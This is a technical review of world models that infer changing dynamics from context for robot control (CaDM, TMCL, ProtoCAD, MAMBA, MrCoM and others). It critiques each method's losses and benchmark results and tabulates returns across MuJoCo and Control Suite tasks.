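| Task | Plain | Stacked | GrBAL | ReBAL | Plain + CaDM | Ensemble | Ensemble + CaDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 125 | 132 | 88 | 48 | 154 | 171 | 187 |
| Pendulum | −928 | −1,308 | −1,028 | −861 | −594 | −986 | −706 |
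| HalfCheetah | 1,027 | 761 | −44 | 658 | 1,556 | 2,020 | 7,087 |
| Ant | 520 | 417 | 47 | 73 | 1,316 | 1,075 | 2,121 |
| CrippledHalfCheetah | 870 | 545 | −9 | 905 | 1,375 | 1,917 | 2,619 |
| SlimHumanoid | 1,004 | 876 | −563 | 86 | 1,229 | 759 | 904 |

The largest gain was on HalfCheetah. With CaDM, the ensemble's return was 8,264 in training, 7,087 in the moderate scenarios (86% of its training return) and 4,662 in the extreme ones (56%). Without CaDM, those percentages were 46% and 33%.

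On other tasks, much of CaDM's benefit faded outside the training range. On Ant, the ensemble's return fell by 9% from the training to the moderate scenarios without CaDM and by 26% with it, although the return with CaDM was still about twice as high. On CrippledHalfCheetah, CaDM raised the training return from 1,847 to 3,295, but in the extreme scenarios the two agents scored 1,228 and 1,294. An encoder that removes the averaging over training scenarios would produce this pattern even if it extrapolated poorly. On SlimHumanoid, CaDM helped little in any scenario, and the differences were small compared with the spread between runs.

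Stacking past transitions lowered the return on five of the six tasks, in training and in both test ranges. Only CartPole improved, and very slightly. Several of the drops are within the noise, but Pendulum's training return fell from −419 to −1,159. The stacked model receives much the same history as CaDM's encoder, so the difference between them must come from the separate encoder and its loss rather than from access to the past.

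The results for GrBAL are hard to reconcile with those of Nagabandi and colleagues. On HalfCheetah it scored 117 even in the training scenarios, compared with 1,561 for the plain model, so little can be concluded from this comparison about how well it generalises. Lee and colleagues used the published reference code, but they varied mass and damping, whereas the original tests varied terrain and disabled joints. This difference can't fully explain the poor results, because GrBAL also did badly on CrippledHalfCheetah, which is close to one of the original tests.

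To find out which parts of the loss matter, Lee and colleagues trained three versions of the model on HalfCheetah and tested them in the extreme scenarios. Extending the forward loss from one step to several improved the return, and adding the backward loss improved it again. They also added the context vector to the inputs of PPO, a model-free algorithm. In the moderate scenarios, PPO's return rose from 808 to 1,224 on HalfCheetah and from 3,761 to 4,976 on SlimHumanoid. This suggests the vector can be useful without a planner, though the scores varied widely between runs.

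### TMCL: several prediction heads

CaDM has one forward predictor, which must change its behaviour smoothly as $z_t$ changes. This may be difficult when the scenarios form distinct groups, such as ants with different crippled legs. TMCL, which Seo and colleagues introduced later in 2020, has a shared network with $H$ separate output layers, or heads. Each head makes its own prediction, and training improves only the head that was most accurate over a whole segment of a trajectory:

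$$\min_{h \in \{1,\dots,H\}} \; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=t}^{t+M-1} \log f_h(s_{i+1}|s_i,a_i,z_i)$$

With two heads, one can specialise in the light cart and predict gains of 0.10, while the other specialises in the heavy cart and predicts 0.05. Choosing the head by a whole segment matters because both heads fit a single transition with the motor off equally well. On Hopper, when Seo and colleagues chose the best head separately for each transition, all five training masses had almost the same mix of heads, so the heads hadn't specialised.

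TMCL keeps CaDM's context encoder and additional losses. It plans with whichever prediction head had the lowest squared error over the last ten transitions. The heads separated the training scenarios well on CartPoleSwingUp, where at least 95% of the trajectories with any given mass went to a single head. The separation was less clear on HalfCheetah, where one head received 87% of the trajectories with the heaviest body but also 26% of those with a body a fifth as heavy.

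On unseen HalfCheetah masses, TMCL achieved an average return of 19,280, compared with 2,224 for the ordinary ensemble. These figures are not comparable with Lee and colleagues' results because the two studies used different training and test masses. On an ant with a crippled leg, TMCL's return was 3.5 times CaDM's. CaDM did not consistently beat the ensemble in these tests, which Seo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning a context from only a few distinct training scenarios.

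Several ablations on HalfCheetah show that the parts depend on one another. Adding heads to the ensemble did not help without the best-head loss and head selection during planning. Averaging the heads' predictions during planning, instead of choosing one head, lost much of the gain. Removing the context encoder reduced the return steeply, though it stayed above the ensemble's. Three heads worked best, and using more split similar scenarios between heads. A designer therefore has to guess roughly how many groups of scenarios there are.

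### Grouping trajectories by their effect

Guo and colleagues saw a different weakness in CaDM. Its loss does not require two context vectors from the same scenario to be similar, so the vectors can encode irrelevant details of the recent states and actions. A simple remedy is to train another network, $h(z_i,z_j)$, to predict whether two vectors come from the same trajectory. This pulls vectors from one trajectory together, but it also pushes apart vectors from two different trajectories of the heavy cart, even though those vectors should match.

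Their relational intervention approach estimates whether two trajectories share a scenario by swapping their context vectors. It holds the state and action fixed, puts each vector into the predictor in turn, and measures how much the predicted next state changes. With $d_{ij}$ for the average change over a batch of states and actions, the estimated similarity is

$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two heavy-cart vectors that both lead to a predicted gain of 0.05 have $d_{ij} = 0$ and $w_{ij} = 1$, however different their numbers are. A heavy and a light vector lead to different predictions and get a lower similarity. The loss on $h$ is then

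$$-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i,j}\Big[q_{ij}\log h(z_i,z_j) + (1-q_{ij})\log\big(1-h(z_i,z_j)\big)\Big]$$

with $q_{ij} = 1$ for vectors from the same trajectory and $q_{ij} = w_{ij}$ for all other pairs. This needs no labels for the scenarios. It does need a predictor that already responds to the context vector, since a predictor that ignored it would make every pair look alike.

The table compares the three methods on test scenarios from the moderate and extreme ranges together.

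| Task | Error, CaDM | Error, TMCL | Error, relational | Return, CaDM | Return, TMCL | Return, relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.003 | −714 | −691 | −588 |
| Hopper | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 845 | 999 | 1,057 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 5,877 | 9,040 | 10,859 |
| CrippledHalfCheetah | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.053 | 3,656 | 3,999 | 4,819 |
| Ant | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1,660 | 2,995 | 3,298 |
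| SlimHumanoid | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 859 | 2,099 | 2,433 |

The relational approach had the lowest error and the highest return on every task, but some of the margins are uncertain. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation of the error was 0.21 for the relational approach and 0.62 for TMCL. TMCL had a higher error than CaDM on that task but earned a much higher return.

Guo and colleagues' own measurements raise doubts about their explanation. They clustered the context vectors with a standard algorithm and scored how well the clusters matched the true scenarios, with 1 being a perfect match and 0 being chance. The relational approach scored 0.94 on Pendulum and 0.31 on HalfCheetah, but only 0.04 on SlimHumanoid, where CaDM scored 0.03. The relational approach's return on SlimHumanoid was still nearly three times CaDM's, so better clustering can hardly be the main reason for that gain. The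 extra losses may help training in some other way.

The relational approach doesn't need to choose a prediction head, which Guo and colleagues consider an advantage on terrain that keeps changing. When they ran TMCL without choosing a head at test time, its returns fell well below those of the relational approach but stayed above CaDM's.

### ProtoCAD: inferring context from images

These methods all take joint angles and velocities as input. The state differences that CaDM relies on aren't available from camera images. *Prototypical Context-Aware Dynamics Generalization for High-Dimensional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoCAD, a method built on Dreamer, whose recurrent latent state already summarises past images and actions.

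ProtoCAD learns a set of vectors called prototypes, each of which can come to represent a typical situation. It projects every latent state into the same space as the prototypes and computes the probability $w_k$ that the state belongs to prototype $k$. A slowly updated copy of the projection, applied to a shifted version of the same images, supplies target probabilities $\bar w_k$. The context normally stays the same within an episode, so the loss compares the two halves of a sequence crosswise:

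$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \Big[\bar w_{(1),k}\log w_{(2),k} + \bar w_{(2),k}\log w_{(1),k}\Big]$$

The subscripts (1) and (2) mark the first and second halves. If the early images suggest a heavy walker, the late ones should too. The actor, the critic and the image predictor receive the latent state, its projection and a probability-weighted average of the prototypes. The reward predictor receives only the latent state, because the reward function does not depend on the context.

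Wang and colleagues varied masses and damping in eight Control Suite tasks with image observations and ran five seeds. On unseen values, ProtoCAD's mean score was 13.2% higher than Dreamer's and its median score was 26.7% higher. The median gain depends on how it is computed, and is about 24% when calculated from the published task averages. Scores rose from 451 to 538 on Cheetah Run and from 453 to 585 on Finger Spin, but barely changed on Hopper Stand.

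Wang and colleagues also compared ProtoCAD with a version of Dreamer that had a simpler context loss, and ProtoCAD's mean score was only about 8% higher. ProtoCAD beat DreamerV2 even on the standard tasks, where the dynamics never vary, so some of its advantage on unseen dynamics may come from a better representation of images rather than from inferring a mass.

### MAMBA: remembering across episodes

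Ten transitions may be enough to estimate a mass, but they won't reveal a goal that the agent has not yet found. In MAMBA, Rimon and colleagues adapted DreamerV3 to problems like finding a hidden goal. All the episodes that the agent plays in one scenario form a meta-episode. DreamerV3's recurrent memory could in principle carry information from one episode to the next, but DreamerV3 trains on random 64-step stretches, so it discards whatever the agent learned before each stretch began.

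MAMBA makes three main changes. It adds the last reward and the time step to each observation, because the reward helps to identify the scenario and the model can use the time step to predict when an episode will reset. It runs the recurrent network over the whole meta-episode but computes the losses only at a random sample of steps, to save computation. Early in training, when predictions over long sequences are still inaccurate, it uses only the beginning of each meta-episode, then gradually includes more.

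The table gives average returns over four seeds on held-out scenarios. In Reacher, a two-link arm has to find hidden goals in the right order and remember them. In Escape Room, the agent has to find a door in a circular wall. VariBAD is a model-free meta-learning method that also learns a memory by prediction.

| Task | VariBAD | DreamerV3 | MAMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 1 goal | 474 | 552 | 656 |
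| Reacher, 2 goals | 47 | 247 | 286 |
| Reacher, 3 goals | 0 | 184 | 325 |
| Reacher, 4 goals | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| Escape Room | 71 | 68 | 74 |

On the Reacher tasks, MAMBA and DreamerV3 needed about 10 million steps and VariBAD about 150 million. In the version with one goal, MAMBA and DreamerV3 did about equally well in the first episode, and MAMBA did better in the second and third, as better memory should produce. However, Reacher varies only the goal, not the arm's dynamics. Escape Room does vary the dynamics, because the door's position determines where the agent can pass. On that task, DreamerV3 with MAMBA's hyperparameters scored 73, practically the same as MAMBA.

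Rimon and colleagues also explain why long sequences of goals need not be hopeless. Suppose a scenario consists of $K$ independent sub-tasks, each with $D$ unknown quantities. After training on $N$ scenarios, an agent that estimates the distribution of each sub-task separately can keep its loss of return, compared with the best possible agent, below

$$C K\,\varepsilon^{\alpha/(2\alpha + D)}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\log N}{N}$$

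where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the distribution of scenarios is. If the agent treats all the sub-tasks as one problem, $D$ becomes $DK$ in the exponent. With $\alpha = 1$, $D = 1$ and four sub-tasks, halving the bound takes roughly 8 times as many scenarios in the first case and 64 times as many in the second, ignoring the logarithm. The theorem concerns an idealised agent. Rimon and colleagues use it to motivate predicting one step at a time, as Dreamer does, where VariBAD reconstructs the whole trajectory.

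The network has to process every step of a meta-episode in order, which increases running time. MAMBA trained more slowly than DreamerV3, though it reached a given return at least as fast as the model-free methods did.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

DALI, the method in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, applies CaDM's idea to Dreamer. A separate encoder learns a context vector by predicting forward dynamics and passes it to both the world model and the policy. The vector can be partly interpretable. Changing a component that encoded gravity changed the imagined motion in a physically plausible way.

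CaDM has become a baseline for newer encoders. LDG, the method in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, shapes its context vectors with a contrastive loss, as one version of TAD does. LDG beat CaDM in every environment tested. Adding the same loss to CaDM improved performance considerably on Ant but worsened it on Walker2d, so adding the loss to an existing encoder does not reliably help.

A larger change is to drop the compact context vector and give the model many past transitions directly, much as a language model receives examples in its prompt. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) does this with an image-based world model whose weights stay fixed at test time. The model was trained on scenarios that each had one unusual rule of movement, then tested on unseen pairs of rules. Its accuracy rose from 31.6% with no context to 69.3% with 256 transitions. In a test much like the cart, where the same action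 produced an unfamiliar amount of force, the model identified the correct next image in 11.7% of cases without context and 32.9% with context.

Given these results, the failure of Lee and colleagues' stacked model looks like weaker evidence against feeding in raw history in general, because a model trained on varied scenarios for this purpose can use it. Other recent work again changes the weights at test time, as GrBAL did. *LeMémoire* (2026), a world model with a memory for changing conditions, cites several such methods alongside in-context ones. No approach is clearly best, partly because DALI, LDG and *Scaling to Adapt* each use different test environments.

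### When the history is not informative

An encoder can only extract what the recent transitions contain. Suppose the cart is coasting towards the wall at 1 metre per second with its motor off. Both carts produce identical histories, so a CaDM trained equally on both predicts an average response, as if the mass were 1.33 kilograms. The planner therefore expects to stop within 0.67 metres and starts braking at that distance from the wall. If the cart is the heavy one, the first moment of braking reveals its mass, but it needs a full metre to stop and hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second.

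Braking lightly a few metres earlier would have revealed the vehicle's mass with almost no loss of reward. CaDM's planner does not favour such tests, because it scores actions only by predicted reward and ignores what they would reveal about the context. MAMBA's policy can learn to explore, because its imagined rollouts include a memory that changes with what the agent finds.

How much an encoder benefits from relating transitions to one another depends on the task. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared encoders on benchmarks where a single transition usually identifies the scenario. Encoding each transition separately and averaging the results was enough on most of them. The exception was Finger-Speed, where a robot finger spins a body to a target speed. The finger's actions don't affect the reward when it isn't touching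 the body, and an encoder that could relate transitions to one another did better.

### Outside the training range, and on other bodies

Even an informative history does not guarantee a good prediction in an unfamiliar scenario. With only two carts in the training data, the encoder could learn the formula for the gain per unit of force, or merely learn to output one vector for "light" and another for "heavy". Both solutions fit the data perfectly, but for a 3-kilogram cart the formula gives the correct gain of 0.033, while the labels may give 0.05. The forward predictor also has to handle a context vector it has never received. When Lee and colleagues tested CaDM on CartPole over a wide range of forces and pole lengths, its return fell as the values moved away from the training range, although it still beat the plain model in most cases.

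More context does not always correct a wrong assumption about the dynamics. In one test, *Scaling to Adapt* introduced an unseen rule under which a gate blocked horizontal movement in certain rows. With more context, overall accuracy improved, but it got worse on moves the gate should have blocked, because the model often predicted motion through the gate.

The dynamics can also change during an episode, which makes them harder to infer. GrBAL and ReBAL are designed to handle such changes. CaDM uses a short window, so old transitions drop out after five or ten steps, but its training scenarios stay constant within each episode. ProtoCAD's loss trains the model to assign the same context to the beginning and end of a sequence, which would be wrong if a joint broke halfway through.

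Most of these methods also keep the robot and its reward function the same. GrBAL, ReBAL, CaDM, TMCL and the relational approach all give the planner the true reward. MAMBA is the main exception because it infers hidden goals. None of these methods was designed to transfer between robots with different bodies. CaDM's encoder takes a fixed-length list of state differences and motor commands, with 26 numbers per transition for HalfCheetah and 49 for Ant, so an encoder trained on one cannot accept the other's history as input.

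## One latent model for several robots: MrCoM

MrCoM can use data from robots with different bodies because a small network, the tokenizer, first converts their observations and actions into vectors of the same length. Xiong and colleagues published MrCoM in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026. They reason that robots in the same simulator obey the same physics, so a single model could learn what the robots have in common.

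MrCoM assumes that observations from every scenario map into one latent space, where the same latent state and action always have the same consequences. The light and heavy carts respond differently to the same action, so their latent states must differ even when their positions and speeds are the same.

### A latent state in three parts

At each step, a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, reads the last 20 observations and actions:

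$$C_t = (o_{t-20}, a_{t-20}, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The model then builds a latent state $\tilde s_t$ from three vectors:

$$u_t \sim p(u_t \mid C_t, a_t), \qquad d_t = f(d_{t-1}, u_t, a_t), \qquad h_t \sim p(h_t \mid C_t, h_{t-1})$$

The stochastic part $u_t$ is drawn at random from a bell curve and represents uncertainty about the current step. The deterministic part $d_t$ is a running memory. The auxiliary part $h_t$ is also random. It carries further information from the context and does not depend on the current action.

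DreamerV3 also combines a random vector with a memory, although it uses the letter $h$ for the memory. It updates the memory first and then predicts the random vector from it, whereas MrCoM first predicts $u_t$ from the 20-step context and then uses $u_t$ to update the memory.

In the cart example, 20 steps will usually include a push strong enough to reveal the mass. The auxiliary part would be a natural place to store the mass, because $h_t$ carries over from step to step whatever the current action, while $u_t$ and $d_t$ could follow the cart's motion. The training loss does not enforce this split.

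### The variational loss

As in DreamerV3, encoders that see the actual observation $o_t$ produce their own versions of the random parts, $q(u_t \mid C_t, a_t, o_t)$ and $q(h_t \mid C_t, h_{t-1}, o_t)$. A decoder reconstructs the observation from all three parts. With $p^u$, $q^u$, $p^h$ and $q^h$ as shorthand for the predictors and encoders, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(p^u \,\|\, q^u) + \mathrm{KL}(p^h \,\|\, q^h) - \log p(o_t \mid u_t, d_t, h_t)$$

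The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The first two terms therefore penalise differences between the predictors and encoders, and the last penalises reconstruction errors. The standard variational bound puts the encoder first, as in $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, but the published loss puts it second. The order usually changes the result, so the loss is not strictly the bound that Xiong and colleagues say they derive it from.

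The full loss adds a meta-state term and a meta-value term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_v$$

It includes no term for reward prediction, although the model has a reward module and predicts rewards during its rollouts. The paper does not explain how that module learns.

### The meta-state term repeats an existing term

The meta-state term is meant to make $u_t$ keep only "scenario-relevant" information, which Xiong and colleagues define as the parts of the state that the agent's actions determine. They took the idea from Denoised MDP, an earlier method. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), Denoised MDP counts information as useful if the agent can control it and it relates to the reward.

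MrCoM penalises the mutual information $I(u_t; o_t \mid C_t, a_t)$, which measures how much the observation reveals about $u_t$ beyond what the context and action already reveal. This quantity is hard to compute, so Xiong and colleagues derive an upper bound on it, a KL divergence with the encoder first. They then swap the order, on the grounds that the two versions are nearly equal when the predictor and encoder nearly agree. The result is

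$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{KL}(p^u \,\|\, q^u)$$

This is identical to the first term of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}$. On paper, with the published weights of 1 and 0.1, meta-state regularisation only raises the weight of that term in the full loss from 1 to 1.1.

DreamerV3 also uses one divergence twice, with weights of 1 and 0.1, but the first copy trains only the predictor and the second trains only the encoder. MrCoM's equations don't include this separation, though its code may.

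Xiong and colleagues removed one component of MrCoM at a time and report that the complete system did best throughout. Removing the context hurt performance most. If the code matches the equations, removing $\mathcal{L}_s$ lowers one weight by 9%, which would probably not make a visible difference between averages of five runs.

The term also filters out unpredictable information, whether or not it matters for control. Suppose the cart's observation includes a lamp that blinks regularly, and the cart sometimes hits a bump in the floor. The lamp is irrelevant to control, but its blinking is predictable from the context, so $u_t$ can encode it without increasing the loss. Encoding the bump, which does affect control, increases the loss because the bump comes without warning. Information that $u_t$ leaves out can still enter through $h_t$, because its encoder receives the same observation.

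### The meta-value term

Each training scenario $i$ has its own value function $v_i$, which learns from that scenario's rewards. MrCoM also fits a shared function $v$, the meta-value, to all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[(v_i(\tilde s_t) - v(\tilde s_t))^2\big]$$

The error is smallest when $v$ is the average of the scenarios' values at each latent state. The world model then has to predict next states with the right meta-value:

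$$\mathcal{L}_v = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,v(\tilde s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat s_{t+1} \sim \hat T}\big[v(\hat s_{t+1})\big]\Big|$$

where $\hat T$ is the learned model. A prediction error that leaves the meta-value unchanged adds nothing to this term. The aim is to concentrate the model's accuracy where it affects decisions, without tying the model to a single task.

Averaging can discard what distinguishes the tasks. Suppose one scenario on the floor of 10 by 10 squares rewards a high $x$ and another rewards a high $y$ in the same way. The squares (3, 5) and (5, 3) have the same average value, so this term would not penalise the model for confusing them, even though their values differ within each scenario. MrCoM's reconstruction loss reduces this problem because the model still has to represent the whole observation.

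The averaging would do less harm if the latent state identified the scenario. However, MrCoM's context contains observations and actions but no rewards, so the model can't distinguish two scenarios with the same body and different target speeds unless the behaviour in the context reveals the target. Task Aware Dreamer feeds the rewards into its memory to help identify the scenario.

Value-aware losses can also favour an incorrect model when predictions are random, a problem that Voelcker and colleagues analyse. Suppose the value of the next state is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and training compares one random prediction with one observed outcome. A correct model, which predicts 0 and 2 equally often, has a mean squared error of 2. A model that always predicts 1 has an error of only 1, so training favours it. The difference is the variance of the correct model's predictions. Voelcker and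 colleagues correct for this by estimating the variance from several predictions and subtracting it from the loss.

MrCoM's predictions are random too, and its published equations include no such correction. They use the plain difference, whereas Voelcker and colleagues square it. With single samples, both models in the example would then have an error of 1, so the loss would still not favour the correct one.

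### Training and adaptation

During training, the program repeatedly picks a scenario at random and collects data there with that scenario's own policy. It updates the policy and the scenario's value function $v_i$, then fits the meta-value to all the scenarios' values and trains the world model, which all scenarios share, on the pooled data.

In a target scenario, MrCoM starts with a new policy:

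1. The policy acts in the target scenario, and the program stores the transitions.
2. The world model generates rollouts of five steps from the stored observations.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the real and imagined transitions together.
4. The world model trains further on the data from the target scenario.

Both MrCoM's policy and its world model learn from the target scenario, so its scores are not zero-shot. In the experiment with data from different policies, adaptation took 100,000 steps, but Xiong and colleagues give no figure for their main tests.

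During the first 20 steps of an episode, MrCoM fills the gap in its context with recordings of an expert in the same scenario, replacing them as it gathers its own experience. The recordings may reveal the body's properties and the target speed before the agent has acted. Making them requires an expert for the scenario, which would rarely be available for a robot that nobody has yet learned to control. The paper does not say whether the competing methods received the same recordings.

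### Results on merged data

Xiong and colleagues merged data from the Control Suite's hopper, walker and cheetah to train one world model, then adapted it to one robot at a time. They drew each torso's length and size from within α% of the default, and each target speed from between zero and β% of the robot's top speed. The table gives average normalised returns over five seeds.

| Training range | Test range | Robot | MAMBA | DreamerV3 | CaDM | MrCoM |
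|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 5, β = 20 | the same | Hopper | 43.1 | 52.3 | 41.4 | 57.7 |
| | | Walker | 47.1 | 56.7 | 55.2 | 60.8 |
| | | Cheetah | 52.3 | 53.7 | 47.1 | 48.6 |
| α = 5, β = 20 | α = 10, β = 50 | Hopper | 35.1 | 43.3 | 38.8 | 52.0 |
| | | Walker | 29.4 | 37.5 | 49.7 | 53.2 |
| | | Cheetah | 49.5 | 43.2 | 42.7 | 45.2 |
| α = 10, β = 50 | the same | Hopper | 38.3 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 52.1 |
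| | | Walker | 29.3 | 38.2 | 29.6 | 40.1 |
| | | Cheetah | 28.7 | 40.1 | 37.1 | 45.8 |
| α = 10, β = 50 | α = 20, β = 100 | Hopper | 21.3 | 36.6 | 21.2 | 48.1 |
| | | Walker | 16.5 | 30.0 | 26.1 | 47.5 |
| | | Cheetah | 27.4 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 44.7 |

Xiong and colleagues write that MrCoM was best in 11 of the 12 cases, but in their results it was best in 10. DreamerV3 and MAMBA each had the top score in one cheetah case.

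MrCoM's individual wins are uncertain. Standard deviations are mostly between 8 and 20 points, and in all 12 cases MrCoM's one-standard-deviation range overlaps that of its strongest rival, although this does not rule out a real difference. Even the largest gap, 17.5 points over DreamerV3 on the walker in the widest test, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 34 points. The 12 cases together provide stronger evidence, with an average of 49.7 for MrCoM and 43.0 for DreamerV3.

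MrCoM's average score also fell the least when the test range widened, by 2.4 points compared with 5.5 for CaDM, 8.5 for DreamerV3 and 9.9 for MAMBA. Part of this advantage may be noise, since MrCoM's walker score rose from 40.1 to 47.5 in the widest test, which should have been harder.

These out-of-distribution tests are milder than Lee and colleagues' moderate and extreme ones, where every test value lies outside the training range. Here the test range includes the training range, so when α rises from 5 to 10 and β from 20 to 50, half of the torso lengths and 40% of the target speeds still come from the training range. The agents also train on the target scenario before the final scoring.

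In Xiong and colleagues' tests, MAMBA has the lowest average of all, though it did far better than Dreamer at unseen target speeds in Ying and colleagues' zero-shot test on the cheetah. Xiong and colleagues suggest that their scenarios don't break down into independent parts, although MAMBA's theory assumes they do. But further training may explain the result instead, because MAMBA's strength is inferring a hidden goal from past rewards, which helps less once an agent can train a policy in the target scenario.

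### Changing only the body or the observations

Xiong and colleagues also fixed the target speed at half the top speed and varied only the torso. They write that MrCoM won 5 of 6 cases and that its returns fell less than the others' outside the training range. Their table contains 12 cases. MrCoM won 5 of the 6 in-distribution cases, but only 2 of the 6 out-of-distribution ones, both on the walker. The averages over the six cases of each kind are:

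| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMBA | 51.9 | 41.2 | 10.7 |
| DreamerV3 | 55.5 | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| CaDM | 54.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| MrCoM | 61.7 | 52.0 | 9.7 |

MrCoM had the highest average in both columns, but its average fell about as much as DreamerV3's and more than CaDM's. So when only the dynamics changed, MrCoM performed better overall but was no more robust to the change.

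In another experiment, the researchers altered the observations in four ways: adding random noise to every number, appending numbers of pure noise, masking a random 10% of the numbers, or masking a fixed 10%. MrCoM had the best score in 7 of 12 cases, not 8 as the paper states, and the results table has no error bars. Its lead was clearest with noise on every number, where it averaged 62.6, compared with 57.5 for MAMBA, the next best.

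The appended numbers test the meta-state term most directly, because the term should filter out such irrelevant input. In those cases MrCoM averaged 60.2, between DreamerV3's 61.4 and MAMBA's 59.7. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that MrCoM ignores distractions better, which is what one would expect if the term only changes a weight from 1 to 1.1.

### What merging the robots cost

An appendix repeats the main experiment with a separate model for each robot, using the same ranges of torso and target speed. A comparison with the merged results shows whether data from other robots helped or hurt. The averages over all 12 cases are:

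| Method | One robot per model | Three robots merged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMBA | 40.3 | 34.8 | −5.5 |
| DreamerV3 | 50.6 | 43.0 | −7.6 |
| CaDM | 45.6 | 39.4 | −6.3 |
| MrCoM | 51.5 | 49.7 | −1.9 |

With one robot per model, MrCoM was less than a point ahead of DreamerV3 and scored higher in 6 of the 12 cases. Its advantage on merged data comes almost entirely from its score dropping less than DreamerV3's when the robots share a model. So its design appears to reduce interference, where training on one robot makes the model worse for another.

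The results give little evidence that training one model on several robots improved performance. MrCoM's merged model beat its single-robot models only in the widest test, by 1.6 to 2.8 points, which is well within the noise. Merging barely changed the hopper's average score (52.3 before and 52.5 after), while the cheetah's score fell by 4.5 points.

Even the reduction in interference is uncertain. If the 12 cases were independent, the standard error would be about 2.7 points for DreamerV3's loss of 7.6 points and about 2.3 for MrCoM's loss of 1.9. DreamerV3 probably did get worse, while MrCoM may have lost nothing. But the difference between the two losses, 5.8 points, has a standard error of about 3.5, so chance could explain it. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several cases may come from the same trained model.

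A merged model that scores two points lower may still be worth having, since it replaces three models. The experiments don't show how much adaptation work it saves, because they include no agent trained from random weights on the same amount of target data.

### An offline precursor: the Task-prompt Generalised World Model

MrCoM's use of context has a precursor from 2023, by a team that included two of the same researchers. Xiong, Meng and colleagues, in *Task-Prompt Generalised World Model in Multi-Environment Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained one world model on fixed recordings from several robots, with no new interaction during training. Their system, TGW, has three modules:

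- **Task-state prompter.** It turns recent observations and actions into a sequence of vectors, the prompt, which tells the other modules what task they are dealing with. At the start of an episode the prompt comes from the task's recordings, as MrCoM's context later did.
- **Generalised dynamics module.** A transformer predicts a deterministic state from the prompt, and the deterministic state determines the mean and variance of a random one. The module predicts the next observation from both.
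- **Reward module.** It predicts the reward from the prompt and both predicted states.

An agent that learns from recordings can be misled by a model's errors in states that the recordings do not cover. TGW therefore trains several dynamics models and lowers the predicted reward where they disagree:

$$r = \hat r - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$ is the variance of their predicted deterministic states and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. A standard algorithm then trains a policy on the model's rollouts.

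The tests used recordings of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d at four levels of quality from D4RL, a public collection. On merged data, TGW had the best score in 10 of 12 cases. The table gives averages of the 12 results. Prompt-DT is a transformer that outputs actions directly and also receives a prompt, CQL is a model-free method, and MOPO and MOReL are model-based.

| Method | One robot per model | Three robots merged |
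|---|---|---|
| TGW | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| Prompt-DT | 53.6 | 47.7 |
| CQL | 54.9 | 36.4 |
| MOPO | 36.6 | 26.5 |
| MOReL | 64.4 | 24.6 |

The pattern resembles MrCoM's. On single robots, MOReL had a slightly higher average than TGW. Merging lowered every method's return, by about 6 points for each of the two methods with prompts and by 10 to 40 for the others.

TGW's ablation suggests that the prompt does more than identify the robot being controlled. Without the prompt, the average on merged data fell from about 57 to 20. The average fell by a similar amount, from 63 to 25, when each model covered only one robot and had no need to identify it. Xiong and colleagues suspect that prediction errors build up faster when the transformer has no information about the past. Removing the random state lowered the merged average to about 42, and removing the penalty for disagreement lowered it to 48.

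They also tested TGW on goals outside its training data. They used two sets of tasks, one where a cheetah must run at a target speed and one where an ant must move in a target direction. From each set they picked ten tasks at equal intervals, trained on the first five and tested on the rest. Prompt-DT's performance fell sharply on the later cheetah tasks, which were furthest from the training tasks, while TGW's stayed fairly stable. On the ant tasks, performance recovered for the last directions, because directions form a circle and the tenth task is close to the first.

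TGW did best when given the true reward function for the new task, and next best when it fine-tuned its reward module on data from that task. A new speed or direction changes only the reward, so this result is consistent with a dynamics model that carried over and a reward predictor that needed replacing. Unlike the merged D4RL tests, this test does not require the model to handle a new body.

### Cases where other robots' data did help

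Larger collections of robots give clearer evidence of positive transfer. In *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a transformer called TrajWorld on 1.3 million trajectories from 80 environments, excluding Gym's HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They fine-tuned it on 15 D4RL datasets from those three robots. On 12 of the 15, the pretrained model had a lower average prediction error than the same model trained from scratch.

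TrajWorld treats each number in an observation or action, such as a joint's angle, as a separate input and uses the recent history to infer how the numbers relate, so it doesn't need observations of a fixed length. Yin and colleagues also tried padding every observation with zeros to a common length and pretraining an ensemble of simpler networks. Its predictions on the new robots were worse than without pretraining. Whether data from other robots help therefore depends partly on how the model represents different bodies.

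Some of the 80 environments have bodies similar to the three test robots. When Yin and colleagues removed two of the data sources, including one made up of varied walking bodies, pretraining still gave a significant benefit.

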